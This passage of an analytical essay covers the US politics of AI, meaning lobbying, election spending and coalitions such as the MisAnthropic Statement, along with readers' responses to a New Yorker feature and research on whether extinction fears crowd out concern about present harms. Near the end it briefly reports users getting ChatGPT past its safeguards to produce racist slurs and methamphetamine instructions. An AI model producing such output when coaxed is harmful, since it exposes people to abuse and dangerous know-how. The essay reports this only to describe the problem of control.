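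OpenSecrets later calculated a total of that kind, $957 million for all of 2023, which appears in Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. The $569 million was probably an earlier version. Such totals include much spending that has nothing to do with AI, since General Motors and a property insurers' association were among the ten clients with the most AI lobbyists. Henshall (2024) pointed out in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* that nobody knows the exact amount spent on AI alone. Even in 2025, a record year, lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

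The Alliance's "billions" were also a poor comparison, because they referred to the resources behind universities, research centres and think tanks, not to lobbying. A count of lobbyists is more useful. Public Citizen found that 85% of the lobbyists hired to work on AI issues in 2023 represented corporations or trade groups aligned with them. Some of those clients may have wanted regulation, and lobbying records don't cover other kinds of influence. For example, OpenSecrets cited a Politico report that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. Still, there is little support for the claim that business was outspent in Washington.

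The Alliance later campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* reported that the group's public appeal contained several false claims, including that the bill would give a new state body "police powers". Chau did not respond to Transformer's request for comment about his remarks. The Alliance now lists him as a former executive director.

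### New alliances in 2025 and 2026

Political spending soon grew much larger. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political committee meant to repeat the success of the cryptocurrency industry's election spending. The firm and OpenAI had supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Fortune (2025) reported, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill after opposition from both parties. By the end of June 2026 the two biggest AI committees had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

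The two-camp division still fits this contest fairly well, because the main question is whether governments should restrain AI companies. But the camps don't match the political parties. Quartz quoted Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, accusing the companies of "replaying what they did with social media". The Alliance for the Future had courted conservatives in its manifesto by promising that AI would replace soulless office work. By 2026 a similarly named group, the Alliance for a Better Future, was appealing to conservatives to support the opposite side. Littlejohn, in *Fighting for a Better Future*, welcomed the group's launch and argued that government should steer technology towards strengthening the family, which is a reason to regulate AI even if it never threatens to kill anyone.

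In autumn 2026 Donald Trump came to take AI risk more seriously while keeping most of the accelerationists' policy. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

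The division fits people inside the AI companies least well. By late July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). These employees build the most advanced AI but call for a more measured pace, so they are not accelerationists, and most do not oppose the technology either.

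On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Verdon signed alongside his opponents Nate Soares and the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, and so did Torres, who has spent years criticising both camps. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported a statement by Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognised the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good.

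The statement's wording helped make it possible for both Verdon and PauseAI to sign. The signatories complain that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can read as a charge of regulatory capture. In its own announcement, as Constantin reports it, the center accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The statement proposes no law, pause or release of open models, so they could both sign it without agreeing on whether Anthropic's rivals should slow down.

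## How did readers and participants respond?

The few known responses to Marantz's article are a forum post, a letter to the editor, some blog posts and comments, and criticism from one person who appears in the piece. None comes from an accelerationist. Because these people chose to respond, their responses are poor evidence of what most readers thought, but their objections can still be judged on their merits.

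### Praise from inside, complaints from outside

Covarrubias told fellow readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that the article had pleasantly surprised him. He found it honest, balanced and even funny. Although it took no position on AI safety, he thought it showed the field in a good light.

Outsiders were less charmed by the people in the article. On 22 March 2024 Paul Slade brought it up on the community site MetaFilter, in a discussion titled *“I actually think that AI fundamentally makes us more human.” (BOOOO)* (2024), about a South by Southwest audience that had booed a video praising AI. Slade called the article interesting, but thought the boosters in it were repeating the utopian promises of the early internet and ignoring warnings just as the internet's boosters had.

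The reviewer SamECircle disliked both camps and filed the article under "Skip Without Guilt". The review compared the doomers to a cult that expects a comet, and the accelerationists to neighbours who believe in the same comet but plan to catch it in a butterfly net and sell it. SamECircle argued that readers would take the article as support for its ideas because it lacked "a voice for the sane".

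That objection depends on doubting that AI is, or will soon be, very powerful, which was easier to doubt in March 2024, before the Olympiad results and the Hugging Face break-in. A critic who accepted that AI was powerful but disagreed about the consequences would have served readers better.

In *New Yorker article on AI debate*, Lasken, a general reader, called the article informative but biased because it asks what AI will do and neglects what people will do with it. Lasken compared this to discussing a child's development without mentioning the parents. The post's main example is atomic physics, where the harm came from human decisions rather than the structure of the atom. Most of the physicists who first explored the atom were not thinking about weapons, but rumours of a German bomb led many of them to support the Manhattan Project.

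Misuse belongs in any account of AI risk, and Yoshua Bengio included it in his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. But Lasken also assumes that an AI will do whatever its designers want, whether they want a medical system or mass killing, and the alignment problem is a reason to doubt this.

### Can a portrait show whether the doomers are right?

Paul Crowley, who appears in the article, objected mainly to its focus on the interviewees rather than the ideas they discussed, according to Covarrubias.

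How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from the article. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the case for existential risk as a few claims that can be examined separately. Olle Häggström is a Swedish mathematician whose own work is mostly on the safety side. His claims are that:

- it is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world;
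- someone could do so in the not-too-distant future;
- unless its makers take care to align it, such a machine may put other goals ahead of human welfare.

He supports the first claim by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence through crude trial and error, which is very unlikely to have found the best possible brain. Nothing a reporter could learn about Berkeley's social life is relevant to that argument, or to the third claim, which depends on how training shapes an AI's goals.

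A portrait is more useful for judging the claim about timing. Few readers can assess forecasts of AI progress, so most have to decide whom to trust. Häggström observes that people expect transformative AI sooner the closer they are to San Francisco and Silicon Valley. People there may see the evidence earlier, or they may persuade one another. A reporter who spends time with them can find out who learned from whom, who stands to make money, and whether people live as though they believe their own forecasts. If a hundred people took their views from the same few writers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements.

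So a portrait can give readers reason to trust a group's testimony more or less. But no portrait, flattering or not, can show whether the group is right, because a belief held for purely social reasons can still be true.

Critics of AI safety have often dismissed its claims because of who makes them. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how the public discusses extreme risks, cites a Washington Post story about students at elite universities who had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". The story traced the idea to "the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. Even if that description is accurate, it doesn't show whether the students' fear is justified.

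Häggström makes the same complaint about Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who connect the AI safety movement with eugenics and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. He calls this "grievance archaeology". He also says that AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. But he then speculates about their psychology himself, suggesting, for example, that people who see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike. He labels this as speculation and argues for the risk first, but explaining why people hold a belief still doesn't show that the belief is false.

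Crowley's objection is therefore good if readers use the article to judge whether AI is likely to kill them, but weaker if they want to know who worries about this and how those people live.

### Were AI ethicists missing?

In a letter in The New Yorker's 8 April 2024 issue, Dan Turkel objected that the two camps do not speak for the whole AI industry and that the article left out AI ethicists.

Five months before the article, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, first published in The New York Times, had described different sides in the debate: "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". The reformers are AI ethicists such as Safiya Umoja Noble and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. They point to software that marks down women's CVs and to contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. The warriors present AI as a contest with China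 or a defence against terrorists, some out of real concern about national security and others for profit.

Of the essay's categories, only the doomsayers correspond closely to one of Marantz's camps. The accelerationists have no category, and the investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to "accelerate" technology, appears among the warriors. The essay supports Turkel's point about the missing ethicists, but it also shows how much any list of camps depends on what its writers consider important. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a paper later updated to cite Marantz's article, states the general objection in its title.

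Häggström describes AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism as an "unhappy triangle" in which any two can side against the third:

| Alliance | Opponent | Why they might join forces |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and accelerationism | Safety | Both doubt that AI threatens human existence |
| Safety and accelerationism | Ethics | Both have roots in the same futurist movements |
| Ethics and safety | Accelerationism | Both want developers to take risks seriously and proceed with caution |

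At a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, joined the accelerationist Yann LeCun in arguing against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Häggström wants ethics and safety to unite. Torres groups safety with accelerationism, and expects safety advocates to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment. SamECircle's joke about the comet relies on the same grouping.

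Readers who meet only doomers and accelerationists don't learn about these choices, which is the best argument for Turkel's objection. But a feature about a subculture need not represent an industry, so the omission is a fault mainly if readers take the article as covering the whole AI debate.

### Do the two concerns compete?

The omission would matter more if concern about extinction drew attention away from present harms, as Reilly and many AI ethicists believe it does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the fear behind this view as one of "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative dangers.

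Häggström points out that this depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. If we divide attention to AI's effects on society between the two fields, then:

change for AI ethics = change in total attention − change for AI safety

Suppose newspapers run 20 more articles a month about AI safety. If the combined total for AI safety and AI ethics stays the same, ethics loses 20 articles. If that total rises by 30 because readers have become more interested in AI, ethics gains 10.

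Häggström cites two early studies that suggest the total does grow. Erich Grunewald examined several measures of attention and resources after the open letters on AI risk in spring 2023 and found that AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of the year. Much else happened in AI that year, so the letters may not have been the cause. In an experiment by D. Friedrich, people became more supportive of work on AI ethics after reading about AI safety concerns.

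*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a larger test, consisting of three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short texts, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various dangers and benefits.

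In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale, and ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

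In his 2025 post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Zvi Mowshowitz called these findings "rather definitive". They are good evidence about how individuals react to a few headlines, but they do not measure what editors print, what foundations fund or what lawmakers have time for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, draws the same distinction and treats the wider question as open. Hoes also made a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

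Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, once made the distraction argument himself. In remarks Mowshowitz quotes, Narayanan says he was wrong about both individuals and politics. He thinks that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they are unwilling to work together.

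Mowshowitz is less consistent, since his title presents the two concerns as complements, but he also says that AI ethics has been "poisoning the well" for existential risk in Washington, where the word "safety" had become unwelcome to the Trump administration. If so, the concerns can still compete in politics, to the detriment of AI safety. A commenter on his post also noted that Hoes and Gilardi had tested only one direction, so their study doesn't show whether worrying about bias makes people worry less about extinction.

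*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One version holds that such talk increases hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent and lets companies steer discussion towards the future. According to the analysis, a critic has to show that each effect occurs, that talk of extinction causes it, and that it draws effort away from present harms. The analysis accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could have this effect.

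AI safety advocates also reply that the catastrophe may not be distant. Schneier and Sanders warned that a dogmatic longtermist would sacrifice people alive today to prevent a distant catastrophe. The first reader to comment on *AI Risks*, commenting as Medo, answered that many people now expected human-level AI within ten years, and that climate policy also imposes some costs now to avoid greater harm later. Häggström similarly recommends that safety advocates stop relying on appeals to future generations and say plainly that AI could kill their readers' families within years.

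He had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that the calls to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. Safety advocates sometimes dismiss AI ethics, and another commenter on Mowshowitz's post recalled Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that small modern issues had "derailed" work on preventing extinction. Engineers have a different criticism of AI ethics, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". They object that demands for justice or inclusivity can be too vague to use as instructions for building a model.

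Researchers in the two fields mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations were within one field. The fields may be less separate than that suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model classify 3,536 papers by how they treated the other field. It placed only 32 in "radical confrontation", 72 in polite coexistence, and 59 in "critical bridging", which means looking for common ground without hiding disagreements. The remaining 95% counted as disengaged, though a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to mention the other field.

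Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, weak governance and results that others cannot reproduce. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Alexander described how users had already made it produce racist slurs or instructions for cooking methamphetamine, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. He argued that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared being killed by it had the same immediate problem, because the companies "do not know how to control their AIs".
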